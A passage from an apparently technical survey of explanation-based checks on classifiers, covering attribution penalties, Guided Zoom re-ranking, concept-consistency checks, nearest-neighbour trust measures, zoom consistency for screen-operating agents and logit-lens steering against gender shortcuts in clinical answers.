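Because the score comes from hiding whole regions, it can capture a large change in output that the slope at the original image would miss. But an image with most regions blanked out is unlike ordinary training data, so the network's response to it may not show how it treats the whole picture. The losses apply only to images that the network already classifies correctly with a probability above 0.75, and only at every tenth training step. Even so, the researchers measured that the search made each pass through the data 1.8 to 10.9 times slower.

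As controls, Chen and colleagues used the same object masks with two methods without an attribution loss. Random Background Removal sometimes replaces everything outside the object with a uniform colour. Mixed-Rand pastes the object onto a background from another training image. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. CLIP is a network pretrained on images with captions, and ViT is a transformer for images.

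| Dataset and network | No masks | 2017 penalty | Random Background Removal | Mixed-Rand | Subset penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 | 53.6 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
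| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

The subset penalty had the highest average accuracy, 68.6%, compared with 67.6% and 67.4% for the two controls, Random Background Removal and Mixed-Rand. The average without masks was 64.2%, so changing the backgrounds accounts for roughly three quarters of the gain. At least one control beat the subset penalty in three of the six rows. The largest improvement, almost 15 points for ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, appeared with every method that used the masks. The attribution loss seems to help beyond changing the backgrounds for ViT and ResNet-101 on ImageNet-S, where it beat the better control by about 2.5 points.

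Chen and colleagues then checked the Saliency-Bench networks with maps that were not part of the training loss. They used RISE, which hides random parts of the image, and a gradient-based method, and counted how often the highlighted region overlapped the object. The overlap increased in five of six comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning. For ResNet-101, it rose from 40.3% to 46.0% with RISE and from 37.9% to 48.9% with Grad-CAM. For CLIP with the gradient-based method, it fell from 33.5% to 32.9%. This is a better result than for last-layer attention in text, where other maps hardly changed. But the 2017 penalty also reached 48.3% with Grad-CAM, and the researchers report only accuracy for the two background controls, so the masks alone might also have changed the maps.

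Overlap and accuracy did not always improve together. When Chen and colleagues trained ViT on Saliency-Bench with the deviation loss alone, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 53.6% while overlap fell from 49.3% to 48.1%. Adding the redundancy loss raised accuracy to 56.9% and overlap to 50.3%.

They also applied the method to an agent that operates a phone from screenshots. They collected 936 tasks that each require one tap. The mask for each task is a box around the correct button. The attribution covers all the text the agent generates, including its written reasoning and the tap. One control blurred or blanked the screen outside the box during training, and another used reinforcement learning to reward taps on or near the button.

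| Training | Successful taps | Distance error | Attribution overlaps the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.61% | 94.71 | 81.5% |
| Fine-tuning with altered screens | 86.15% | 85.26 | 84.6% |
| Reward for correct taps | 87.69% | 78.42 | 76.9% |
| Subset penalty | 89.23% | 78.64 | 86.2% |

The reward made the taps more accurate but lowered the overlap, so an agent can get better at a task without its measured evidence moving towards the button. But the differences are small. The four success rates match 55, 56, 57 and 58 correct taps out of 65, so each step in the table may be a difference of only one task. Chen and colleagues trained each version only once and call the study preliminary.

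They also do not claim that the penalty gives the network the right causal basis for its predictions. They consider a mask weak and possibly incomplete guidance, and say that overlap with it and agreement between attribution methods "do not establish causal grounding, distribution-shift robustness, or deployment safety". This caution is justified, because their accuracy tests use photographs from the same collections as the training photographs, as did the experiments of Rao and colleagues. Someone would have to test the network on ducks without water to find out whether it now relies less on the water behind a duck.

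## Comparing test evidence with training evidence: Guided Zoom

Guided Zoom finds the parts of a new image that support each of a network's leading guesses, and favours the guess whose evidence most resembles the evidence behind correct decisions in training. The definition of coherence does not specify how to measure that resemblance, so Guided Zoom trains a second network to measure it. It needs only the class labels of the training set and does not change the original network's weights, whereas penalties and edits change the weights and require someone to identify the bad evidence first, with a mask, a cleaned image or a label for the confounder.

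Bargal and colleagues designed Guided Zoom for fine-grained classification, where the classes differ only in details, as with bird species, dog breeds or airliner variants. On Stanford Dogs, a collection of about 20,000 photographs of 120 breeds, a standard ResNet-101 gave the correct breed the highest probability in 86.9% of test images (its top-1 accuracy) and one of the five highest in 98.9% (its top-5 accuracy). So for 12% of the images, the correct breed was among the five most probable but not first. Bargal and colleagues suggest that a biased dataset or uneven numbers of training examples can push the wrong class to the top, in which case re-examining the evidence might correct the order.

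In the short workshop paper *Are CNN Predictions based on Reasonable Evidence?*, Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2019) reported better accuracy on two datasets. In a longer conference paper, they set out the algorithm and tested it on three datasets. In the 2021 journal version, Bargal and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art accuracy on four.

### Building the reference pool

For each training image that the network classifies correctly, the procedure computes an attribution map for the correct class with contrastive excitation backprop. Bargal and Zunino explain in a survey of their group's work that this method keeps the evidence unique to the chosen class. This is important when classes look alike. A plain map for a yellow-headed blackbird might cover the whole bird, including the black body it shares with the red-winged blackbird, while a contrastive map should favour the head.

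The procedure then finds the highest point on the map and cuts a 150 by 150 pixel patch around it from the original photograph. Such a patch covers about 11% of a 448 by 448 pixel image, the network's input size. The procedure adds the patch to the reference pool along with the image's class.

A single patch shows too little of a bird, because an attribution map tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. Bargal and colleagues therefore used an existing technique, adversarial erasing, which hides that part to bring out the next one. They covered the strongest evidence with a black square of 85 by 85 pixels and had the network classify the altered image. If it still gave the right class, they computed a new map, cut out a second patch and added it to the pool. They then erased again and added a third patch if the class was still right. For a black-footed albatross, the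 three patches showed the head, the tail and the right wing. For dogs, the first patch was usually the face.

The condition restricts the pool to evidence behind correct decisions. A map of the altered image would not show such evidence if the network could no longer recognise the albatross with its head hidden. The first filter, on the original images, may exclude much less. Bargal and colleagues trained the ResNet-101 for 30,000 steps of 64 images, or about 320 passes through the bird photographs, and a network usually classifies most of its training images correctly after that many passes.

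The black square covers only about a third of the patch's area, so successive patches can overlap. If the second peak lies just beyond the edge of the square, it is about 43 pixels from the first, and the two patches share roughly 70% of their area. In the albatross example the peaks move to different parts of the body, but the procedure does not require this.

The pool is small because each image contributes at most three patches. The bird dataset, CUB-200-2011, has about 6,000 training photographs of 200 species, which gives at most 18,000 patches, or about 90 per species. The limit is about 36,000 patches for the dog dataset and 21,000 for FGVC-Aircraft, which has photographs of 100 aircraft variants.

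### The Evidence CNN

The second network, which Bargal and colleagues call the Evidence CNN (convolutional neural network), is also a ResNet-101. It trains on the patches in the pool, each labelled with the class of the photograph it came from, so it has to learn to recognise an albatross from a single part, such as the head, the tail or a wing. This links an animal's parts to its class without using the part annotations that come with the datasets.

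The patches also give the Evidence CNN a closer view. The original network processes the whole photograph, while the Evidence CNN receives a patch enlarged from 150 to 256 pixels a side and then cropped to 224, so a small marking on the throat takes up far more of its input. Cao and colleagues used a similar idea in 2015, but fed the highlighted regions back into the network that produced them. Guided Zoom uses a separate network trained only on evidence from correct decisions.

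The Evidence CNN learns the comparison, so the system no longer needs the pool after training. At test time, the coherence of a patch with class $c$ is the probability that the Evidence CNN assigns to $c$, so the system does not search the pool for the most similar patch. Computing this probability takes one pass through the network however large the pool was, and a learned comparison can tolerate differences in pose and lighting that would make a pixel-by-pixel match fail. However, the method does not provide a matching training example that a person could inspect. The probabilities also add up to one across the classes for every patch, including a patch unlike anything in the pool, so a meaningless region can still get a high score for some class.

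At test time, the Evidence CNN also receives a kind of patch it was not trained on. Every patch in the training pool supported the correct class. At test time, most of the candidate classes are wrong, and the map for a wrong class selects the part of the image that best supports it. If the photograph shows a chat, the map for "vireo" will tend to select whatever about the chat looks most like a vireo.

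### Choosing between the candidates

For a new image, the method takes the original network's $k$ most probable classes as candidates, with $k$ set to 3 or 5 in the experiments. Each candidate gets its own attribution map and first patch. The method then erases the evidence for that candidate, finds a second patch, erases again and finds a third. When building the pool, it also tested whether the classification survived the erasure, but it skips that test here.

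Let $p(c)$ be the original network's probability for candidate $c$. Let $e_0(c)$, $e_1(c)$ and $e_2(c)$ be the probabilities that the Evidence CNN gives to $c$ for the three patches found for $c$. The total score is

$$T(c) = 0.4\,p(c) + 0.3\,e_0(c) + 0.2\,e_1(c) + 0.1\,e_2(c),$$

and the candidate with the highest total becomes the final prediction. The weights fall from the first patch to the third because the later patches show weaker evidence. Bargal and colleagues used the same weights for birds, dogs and aircraft.

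They illustrate the method with a yellow-breasted chat that the original network took for a yellow-throated vireo. The evidence for "chat" looked more like the chat patches from training, and this pointed to the right answer. With invented numbers, the calculation could go like this:

| Candidate | Original network (weight 0.4) | First patch (0.3) | Second patch (0.2) | Third patch (0.1) | Total |
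|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vireo | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Chat | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The original network scored the vireo 0.10 higher than the chat, but the chat now leads by 0.25. The two scores for the first patch add up to 1.1, which is possible only because they come from different patches. If both maps had peaked at the bird's throat, the Evidence CNN would have received the same patch twice, and its probabilities for the two species could not have added up to more than 1. The comparison would then have added only a second network's classification of a single patch.

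The Evidence CNN's probability for a class counts only on the patch found for that class. If the patch found for "vireo" gets a probability of 0.7 for "chat", the vireo's score falls because less probability is left for it, but the chat's score does not rise.

The patches have a great deal of influence under these weights. Write $\bar e(c)$ for the average of the three patch scores, weighted by one half, one third and one sixth, so that $T(c) = 0.4\,p(c) + 0.6\,\bar e(c)$. The chat then overtakes the vireo whenever

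$$\bar e(\text{chat}) - \bar e(\text{vireo}) \;>\; \tfrac{2}{3}\,\big(p(\text{vireo}) - p(\text{chat})\big).$$

In the example, the average patch scores are 0.73 for the chat and 0.25 for the vireo, a gap that outweighs a lead of up to 0.72 in the original probabilities. If the first network had given the vireo 0.80 and the chat 0.10, the totals would have been 0.47 and 0.48, and the chat would still have won. Even if the first network were completely confident in one class, another class would win if its average patch score were more than 0.67 higher.

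The method can only choose among the classes on the original network's shortlist, so its accuracy with five candidates is at most that network's top-5 accuracy.

### What the check costs

Unlike a training penalty, Guided Zoom adds computation for every image at inference. Five candidates with three patches each require 15 attribution maps and 15 classifications by the Evidence CNN. Each map needs only part of a backward pass through the original network. However, the second and third maps for each candidate are computed on an image with new black squares, so the original network also needs ten more forward passes.

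The Evidence CNN has the same design as the original network, but its input has a quarter of the pixels, so 15 of its classifications take about as much computation as four by the original network. Leaving aside the backward passes, five candidates take about 15 times as much computation as a plain prediction. Using three candidates reduces the count to nine maps, nine classifications and six extra forward passes. The developer also has to build the pool and train a second large network, though only once for each original network.

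### Results on birds, dogs and aircraft

The table gives accuracy in percent on test images. The top-3 and top-5 columns show the highest accuracy Guided Zoom could reach with three and five candidates.

| Dataset | ResNet-101, top-1 | ResNet-101, top-3 | ResNet-101, top-5 | Guided Zoom, 3 candidates | Guided Zoom, 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3 | 92.8 | 95.6 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
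| Dogs | 86.9 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Aircraft | 87.5 | 95.2 | 96.1 | 89.1 | 89.0 |

Accuracy rose on all three datasets, by 3.1 points on birds and 1.6 on each of the others. Always choosing the correct class when it was on the shortlist would have raised accuracy by 13.3 points on birds and 12 on dogs. The evidence from three patches per candidate was therefore far from enough to identify the correct class every time it was on the shortlist.

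These are also net figures. Guided Zoom can replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the gain of 1.6 points on the dogs, or about 136 of the 8,500 test photographs, is the number of answers it corrected minus the number it made wrong. Anyone using the check as a warning would need both numbers, because a change of answer is informative only if the new answer is right much more often than the old one.

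Most of the gain came from the first three candidates. Going from three to five candidates raised the ceiling on birds by 2.8 points but accuracy by only 0.4. It raised accuracy on dogs by 0.1 and did not help on aircraft. The two extra candidates require six more maps and six more classifications, so three seems the better choice for dogs and aircraft.

Bargal and colleagues compared these results with other methods for fine-grained images. RA-CNN, which zooms repeatedly into a single location, reached 85.3% on birds, 87.3% on dogs and 88.2% on aircraft. Guided Zoom did better on all three, and they conclude that several zooms are more useful than one. The evidence for this is uneven. On birds, Guided Zoom led by only 0.1 points, or about six photographs, and only when it used five candidates. On dogs, the plain ResNet-101 was already within 0.4 points of RA-CNN, so the better result is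 partly due to a strong starting network. Even without Guided Zoom, the same network scored higher on dogs than another competitor, OSME + MAMC (86.9% against 85.2%). On birds, OSME + MAMC stayed ahead of Guided Zoom with 86.5%.

MA-CNN, a network that learns to attend to several parts of an object, also scored higher than Guided Zoom, with 86.5% on birds and 89.9% on aircraft. Bargal and colleagues suggest that Guided Zoom could improve such networks, but in the 2019 experiments they added it only to a plain ResNet-101. The gain on MA-CNN might well be smaller, because MA-CNN already examines separate parts, while ResNet-101 can benefit from the close-ups themselves.

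It is hard to tell how much of the ResNet-101's improvement comes from judging evidence, because Guided Zoom adds a second network, a magnified view and a comparison with correct decisions all at once. The 2019 comparison did not include a control with patches from random positions or an average of two ordinary ResNet-101s, either of which would have separated these effects. It also had no version of the main method with only the first patch, so the contribution of the erasing is unknown.

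### The same maps used during training

Bargal and colleagues contrast Guided Zoom with their earlier method, Excitation Dropout, which uses excitation backprop during training. Ordinary dropout discourages overfitting by switching off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Excitation Dropout is more likely to switch off the units that contribute most to the correct answer. It adds no term to the loss, so it is not a penalty.

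In the method Bargal and Zunino describe, a batch of images passes through the network, and excitation backprop gives each unit in the dropout layer a share of the responsibility for the prediction. The method then switches off units at random, with odds that depend on those shares. The network completes the forward pass without them, so it has to rely on other units to reach the answer, and ordinary backpropagation updates the weights. Across several older network designs and four image or video datasets, accuracy was 1% to 5% higher than with standard dropout and other variants. The trained networks spread their activity over more units, and the probability of the correct class fell less steeply when the researchers removed units to make the networks smaller.

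Like the find-another-explanation procedure of Ross and colleagues, Excitation Dropout treats all strong evidence alike, good or bad, and has no reference for what the evidence should be. Guided Zoom uses its pool of training evidence as a reference, but only after the network has made its predictions, so the network never learns from the comparison.

The survey presents both methods as evidence that explanations can make a classifier more accurate, contrary to the common view that explainability must reduce accuracy. For Guided Zoom, that claim applies to the two networks together, because the original network remains just as accurate and just as hard to understand as before. The 2019 experiments did not include a network trained with a penalty for wrong evidence, so they do not show which approach would improve accuracy more on these images.

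### Other maps for the same check

The method does not depend on excitation backprop. In a variant called Ensemble Guided Zoom, Bargal and colleagues dropped the erasing and filled the pool with the first patch from each of three attribution methods: contrastive excitation backprop, Grad-CAM and RISE. RISE needs no access to the inside of a network. It covers the image $I$ with many random masks $M$, records the probability $f$ that the network gives to the class each time, and adds up the masks with those probabilities as weights:

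$$S \;\propto\; \sum_{M} f(I\odot M)\,M .$$

If the network gives the class a high probability when the head is visible and a low one when it is covered, the masks that show the head get large weights and the head stands out in the sum. RISE works on any classifier that returns probabilities, but it is slow because every mask requires another forward pass.

The three methods often highlighted different regions of the same photograph. This makes it harder to tell which region the network used, but it gives the pool more variety. With five candidates, the ensemble reached 85.0% on birds, 88.3% on dogs and 88.9% on aircraft, at most 0.4 points below the version with erasing. Bargal and colleagues conclude that disagreement between maps supplies additional evidence similar to that from erasing. The similar accuracies also mean that accuracy is a poor guide to which map is faithful. A patch can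 help to identify a bird even if the original network did not use that region, because the Evidence CNN classifies the patch separately. The journal version takes the comparison of attribution methods further.

A more recent kind of map might suit the choice between candidates better. Contrastive excitation backprop separates the evidence for "vireo" from the evidence for everything else, but the choice in Guided Zoom is usually between the vireo and one or two close rivals. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) computes maps that compare a class with similar ones. It starts from the similarity between the weights that a classifier uses for different classes. For the blue grosbeak and the grandala, both blue birds, the cosine similarity is 0.42, where 1 would mean that the weights point in the same direction. A standard Grad-CAM map for the grosbeak shows the main regions that raise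 its score, some of which may also raise the grandala's. Finer-CAM highlights what distinguishes the grosbeak from the grandala.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues also use such maps to check whether a classifier's prediction agrees with a species' attributes. The bird dataset has ratings of each species' attributes, and subtracting the look-alike's ratings from the target's shows which attributes ought to separate them. This tests conformity, since it relies on annotations, whereas Guided Zoom would compare the highlighted region with evidence from training. Using pairwise maps in Guided Zoom would take more computation, because five candidates form 20 ordered pairs, each with its own map.

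The classifiers in *Finer-CAM* include linear layers on top of DINOv2 and CLIP, two large pretrained networks released after the first version of Guided Zoom. The accuracies from 2019 measure only what the check added to a ResNet-101, and there may be fewer mistakes for it to correct with a stronger network.

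## Other checks made at inference

Guided Zoom uses its check to re-rank the candidate classes. After a failed check, a system can also abstain and leave the case to a person, or alter the network's computation and answer again. Re-ranking and altering the computation give an answer for every input, but both can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Abstaining avoids that risk, but a system can inflate its accuracy by refusing difficult inputs, so its accuracy means little without the share of inputs it refuses.

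Six other checks also differ from Guided Zoom in what they compare.

| Check | What it compares | Response to a failure | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable concepts | The predicted class with a set of predicted concepts | Abstain | Agreement between two outputs, close to confidence |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | Each layer's output with its outputs for training examples | Abstain or change the class | Familiarity |
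| Trust score | The distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class | Abstain | Relative familiarity |
| Probable-class nearest neighbours | The input with training images from the likeliest classes | Re-rank | Familiarity |
| Zoom consistency | Two successive guesses at a position on a screen | Use another model's answer, or abstain | Confidence |
| Trajectory-guided steering | The preferred answer at an early layer and at the last layer | Alter the computation | Confidence |

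None of the six computes an attribution map, so none shows which parts of the input the network relied on. Familiarity and confidence can help find errors, but a network can be confident about a familiar image for a bad reason.

### Predicting a class together with its concepts

*Unifying model explainability and robustness via reasoning labels*, by Nanda, Ali and colleagues, proposes discarding a prediction when the descriptions a network picks for an image don't fit the class it picks. In a hypothetical example, the system would discard the label "panda" if the network also picked "seats" and "engine". The network has two output layers, one for the class and one for the descriptions. The descriptions come from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, which lists wings and feathers for "bird". On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on the classes reached 88.12% accuracy. The network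 with descriptions was more accurate on the predictions that passed the check. With 60 descriptions per class instead of 20, its accuracy on those predictions was higher still, but the check also rejected more images.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, dropped the requirement that people can name the concepts. In their experiments, a concept is whatever two classes share and the other classes lack. The concept for dogs and cats might be paws or something that nobody has a word for. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so CIFAR-10 has 45 concepts, and each class belongs to nine of them. The researchers kept a trained network fixed and trained only an additional output layer to detect the concepts. The check accepts a prediction $\hat y$ if

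$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat c_i = c_i^{\hat y}\big] \;\ge\; t .$$

$M$ is the number of concepts, $\hat c_i$ is 1 if the concept layer detects concept $i$, and $c_i^{\hat y}$ is 1 if that concept belongs to the predicted class. On CIFAR-10 the threshold $t$ was 1, so all 45 concepts had to match. For example, if the network predicts "cat" but the concept layer detects the nine concepts for dogs, the system gives no answer. Dogs and cats share only one concept, so eight of the detected concepts don't belong to cats and eight cat concepts are missing, which makes 16 mismatches out of 45.

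| Dataset | Accuracy without the check | Inputs refused | Accuracy on accepted inputs | Accuracy on refused inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89% | 9% | 93% | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 30% | 99% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59% | 16% | 65% | 30% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the check discarded about 23 right answers for every 100 images to avoid about seven wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, it refused far fewer images but missed more than half of the errors. Of all test images, about 11% were misclassified and 6.6% passed the check with the wrong class.

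Nanda and colleagues also compared the check with a simpler rule, which applies a standard correction to the network's probabilities and then refuses the least confident predictions. When both refused the same share of images, the network's accuracy on the rest was very similar. On ordinary images, the concepts therefore add little to what the network's confidence already shows.

How the concept layer is trained may explain this. Every training image of a cat has the same nine concepts as its target, whether or not the paws are visible, so the concepts restate the class label. The ConceptNet descriptions have the same weakness, because a bird with hidden wings still gets "wings" as a target. The layer that predicts the class also does not use the concept layer's output. When the network predicts "panda" together with seats and an engine, its two output layers disagree, which is a reason for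 suspicion but does not show that the network relied on seats to predict "panda".

The concept check has a clearer advantage against adversarial attacks, which make small, calculated changes to an image so that the network misclassifies it. On CIFAR-10 it refused at least 98% of the altered images for three of four attacks, and 41% for the fourth. An attacker who knows about the check can try to change both the class and the concepts. This took an average change of 5.31, measured as the straight-line distance between the pixel values of the original and altered images, compared with 0.31 to change only the class and 0.35 to get past the confidence rule. People recognised the larger alterations 85% of the time, but did no better than guessing when the attack changed only the class.

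On CIFAR-100 the check detected only about half of the attacks. Its threshold there was 0.98, and under the published rule a prediction passes even if the concept layer detects no concepts. A hundred classes form 4,950 pairs, and each class belongs to 99 of them. A concept layer that detects nothing still agrees with any predicted class on the other 4,851 pairs, which is exactly 98%.

### Nearest neighbours in the training data

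Guided Zoom compares patches, but several other methods compare whole representations. A representation is the list of numbers that a layer outputs for an input, and it can include features that don't affect the final answer.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, store every layer's output for every training example. For a new input $x$, they find the 75 training examples with the most similar output at each layer and count the neighbours whose label differs from a candidate class $j$:

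$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda}\big|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\}\big|, \qquad p_j(x)=\frac{\big|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}\big|}{|A|}.$$

$\Omega_\lambda$ contains the labels of the neighbours at layer $\lambda$. For each class $j$, the method counts the neighbours across all layers whose label is not $j$. To judge whether this count is high, it compares it with $A$, the counts for a separate set of labelled examples, each computed for the example's true class. The share $p_j$ is the fraction of these examples whose count is at least as high. The method predicts the class with the largest share, and that share is the prediction's credibility. With four layers there are 300 neighbours. If 30 of them have a label other than "seven", and 40% of the labelled examples have a count of 30 or more, then "seven" has a credibility of 0.4.

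Accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits fell only from 99.2% to 99.1%. The researchers then gave the digit network pictures of letters, so no answer could be right. Credibility averaged 6%, while the network's own probability for its most probable digit averaged 33%. Low credibility is therefore a useful sign that an input has little to do with the training data. But this comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of credibility, because credibility also varied widely on ordinary photographs of house numbers, where the network's own probabilities were mostly above 0.8.

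The neighbours are evidence of what a network relied on, but not proof. A popular network had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and an earlier study had presented this as a sign of bias related to skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten nearest training images in that class and found seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped the football out of the photograph, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours were white tennis players on lawns. They concluded that the ball had contributed to the first prediction, in addition to skin colour. They had to change the image to test this because the first neighbours resembled the photograph in several ways.

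Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, reduce the comparison to a ratio:

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the predicted class}} .$$

The distance to a class is the distance to its closest training example, after an optional step that removes outliers. If the predicted class is 2 units away and the nearest other class is 3, the score is 1.5. A score below 1 means that another class is closer, which is a warning. But distances of 200 and 300 also give 1.5, so the score can be high for an input that resembles nothing in the training data.

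On five small benchmark datasets, the score separated right predictions from wrong ones better than the classifier's own confidence. For images, Jiang and colleagues measured distances between the outputs of the network's last layers. They found little or no improvement on digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, and they call the CIFAR-100 outcome "essentially a negative result". They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high enough score means that the prediction agrees with the best possible classifier for that distribution. This doesn't protect against shortcuts, because the best possible classifier for the waterbird photographs can also use the water.

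*PCNN* (2023) uses nearest neighbours to re-rank the classes, and reports better accuracy on fine-grained images for both the classifier and its human users. It combines the classifier C with a second network S, which compares the input with training images from probable classes, and ranks the classes by the product of the two networks' scores, C × S. In the user study, each participant accepted or rejected the predicted species for 30 bird photographs. One group saw five training images of the predicted species beside each photograph, and the other saw one image from each of the five top-ranked species. The system had misclassified half of the 600 photographs in the pool, so a participant who accepted every prediction would have been right about half the time.

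Showing several species makes sense because a good match with the predicted species means less if another species matches just as well. Guided Zoom checks several candidates for the same reason. But *PCNN* compares whole images, so two photographs could match partly because both show the same kind of branch or sky.

### Zoom consistency: comparing two guesses at a position

Models that operate a computer from screenshots have to find the right place to click, and they often do this in two steps. The model first predicts a position on the full screenshot, then predicts again on an enlarged crop of the area around that position. Kim and Chelikavada (2026), in *Zoom Consistency*, noticed that systems usually discard the first prediction, although comparing it with the second takes almost no extra computation and requires no stored training data.

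Positions run from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, so the centre of the enlarged image is at (500, 500). Zoom consistency is the distance between the second guess $\hat p_2$ and this centre:

$$c=\big\|\hat p_2-(500,500)\big\| .$$

If the first guess was right, the target is in the centre of the cut-out area and $c$ should be close to zero. If the first guess missed by a distance $e$ and the second is perfect, then $c=e/r$, where $r$ is the side of the cut-out area as a fraction of the screenshot. The experiments used $r=0.5$, so a first guess 50 units off gives $c=100$. Despite the name, a low value means high consistency. The formula does not hold if the target lies outside the cut-out area, because the second step then cannot find it.

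Kim and Chelikavada tested the measure on 1,581 tasks in professional desktop software. KV-Ground-8B, a model specialised in such tasks, got 87.1% of them right when $c$ was below 30 and 75.6% when it was 250 or more. The probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a lower $c$ than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.60 for this model and 0.59 for Qwen3.5-27B, a larger general-purpose model. Guessing would give 0.5, so $c$ was a weak signal for both. Refusing every task with $c$ of 250 or more would have discarded 47% of the tasks and raised KV-Ground-8B's accuracy only from 80.1% on all tasks to 84.0% on the rest.

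One reason is that $c$ estimates the error of the first guess, while the system clicks on the second. A large distance between the guesses may mean that the second step corrected a mistake, and a small distance can occur when both guesses land on the same wrong button. The measure does not depend on why the model chose a place, so it reflects the model's confidence but not its evidence for the choice.

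The researchers also ran both models on every task and used the answer with the lower $c$. This raised accuracy from the specialist's 80.1% to 80.9%, but it doubled the number of model runs. It corrected 48 of the specialist's answers and replaced 35 correct ones with wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance ($p=0.19$). A perfect choice between the two models would have reached 85.1%. Kim and Chelikavada suggest that an agent could also ask a person to confirm low-confidence clicks before an irreversible action, but they did not test this.

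### Trajectory-guided steering: correcting a preference that stalls

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026), Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner alter a language model's answers about whether a patient has a given disease. The model answers after reading the patient's hospital discharge summary. Their main tests used LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small language model, and 16 diseases for which they consider gender irrelevant to the diagnosis. Changing only the word for the patient's gender changed the answer in 9.7% of cases for gout and 53.5% for hypertension. The method needs no examples with the gender swapped, and its users don't have to know that gender is the shortcut.

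It uses the logit lens, a technique that applies a language model's output layer to the result of an earlier layer. This shows which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. The margin $m$ is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The method compares the margin $m_e$ at an early layer, where the model first starts to commit to an answer, with the margin $m_l$ at the last layer. It then follows these rules:

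- If the two layers favour different answers, it leaves the answer alone.
- If they favour the same answer and the size of the margin has grown by more than a threshold (0.5 in the main tests), it pushes the model further towards that answer.
- If they favour the same answer without enough growth, it pushes against "yes" but leaves "no" alone.

A push means generating the answer again with an adjusted margin:

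$$m' = m + 2\alpha e, \qquad e = m_e \ \text{(towards)} \quad\text{or}\quad e=-m_e \ \text{(against)} .$$

The main tests use $\alpha=0.5$, at which the method adds or subtracts the whole early margin. Suppose the early margin is 3 and the last margin is 2.5. The preference for "yes" has weakened, so the method subtracts 3, and the new margin of −0.5 favours "no".

Sakib and colleagues derived these rules from patterns in the model's answers. When a preference stalled, wrong answers were easier to tell from right ones, whose margins tended to keep growing. When a preference grew, right and wrong answers looked alike. But in most of those wrong answers, the layers favoured the correct answer and the model generated something else, so strengthening the preference could help.

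The table compares the method with three changes to the prompt. The net gain is the number of errors fixed minus the number of correct answers made wrong.

| Correction | Errors fixed | Right answers broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-guided steering | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |
| Instruction to be objective | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| Instruction to use only clinical findings | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
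| Instruction to reason step by step | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |

The two percentages for steering are shares of different totals, since there were far more right answers than errors. The net gain of 201 implies that steering fixed roughly 400 errors and broke roughly 200 right answers. The researchers still had to choose which answers to change, because correcting every document raised the share of correct "yes" answers that they broke from 0.1% to 6.4%. Pushing all answers by the same amount towards "yes" or "no" did more harm than good at every strength they tried.

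The method also gave a net gain with two other small language models and on three other medical datasets, but the gain depends on $\alpha$. On notes about drug use, where models tend to rely on mentions of alcohol and smoking, $\alpha=1$ gave a net gain of 42 answers, while the value of 0.5 used in the main tests gave a net loss of 3. A hospital would therefore need its own labelled examples to choose $\alpha$, even though the method requires no training.

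The size and direction of a preference measure confidence, and the method never identifies the words that produce them. Its corrections still reduced the effect of the gender word. Across the 16 diseases, the share of answers that changed with gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%, and for hypertension it fell from 53.5% to 38.0%. The method fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender was swapped, but only 4.9% of those that remained. An equal push towards the right answer fixed both kinds at nearly the same rate, so ease of correction alone does not explain the difference.

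Five of the 16 diseases had a net loss. The largest loss was for venous insufficiency, where the share of answers that changed with gender also rose from 30.2% to 33.8%. For an individual patient, the trajectory cannot show whether a correction removed the influence of an irrelevant word or replaced a sound reading of the notes.

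## Does agreement with training evidence show that a prediction is sound?

A coherence check such as Guided Zoom rates a prediction as more reliable when its evidence resembles the evidence behind correct decisions in training. This assumes that correct training decisions mostly rested on good evidence, that the attribution map finds the evidence the network actually used, that similar evidence supports the same class, and that any gain in accuracy comes from judging evidence, not from a second network that sees enlarged crops of the image. The first assumption fails if a shortcut works throughout the training set. Correct training decisions then rest on bad evidence, and agreement with them shows only that the network is relying on the same shortcut.

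### A reference pool full of corner squares

Suppose every training photograph of a yellow-breasted chat has a red square in one corner and every photograph of a yellow-throated vireo has a blue one, similar to the grey squares in Decoy MNIST. The argument below is a deduction from how Guided Zoom works, not an experimental result.

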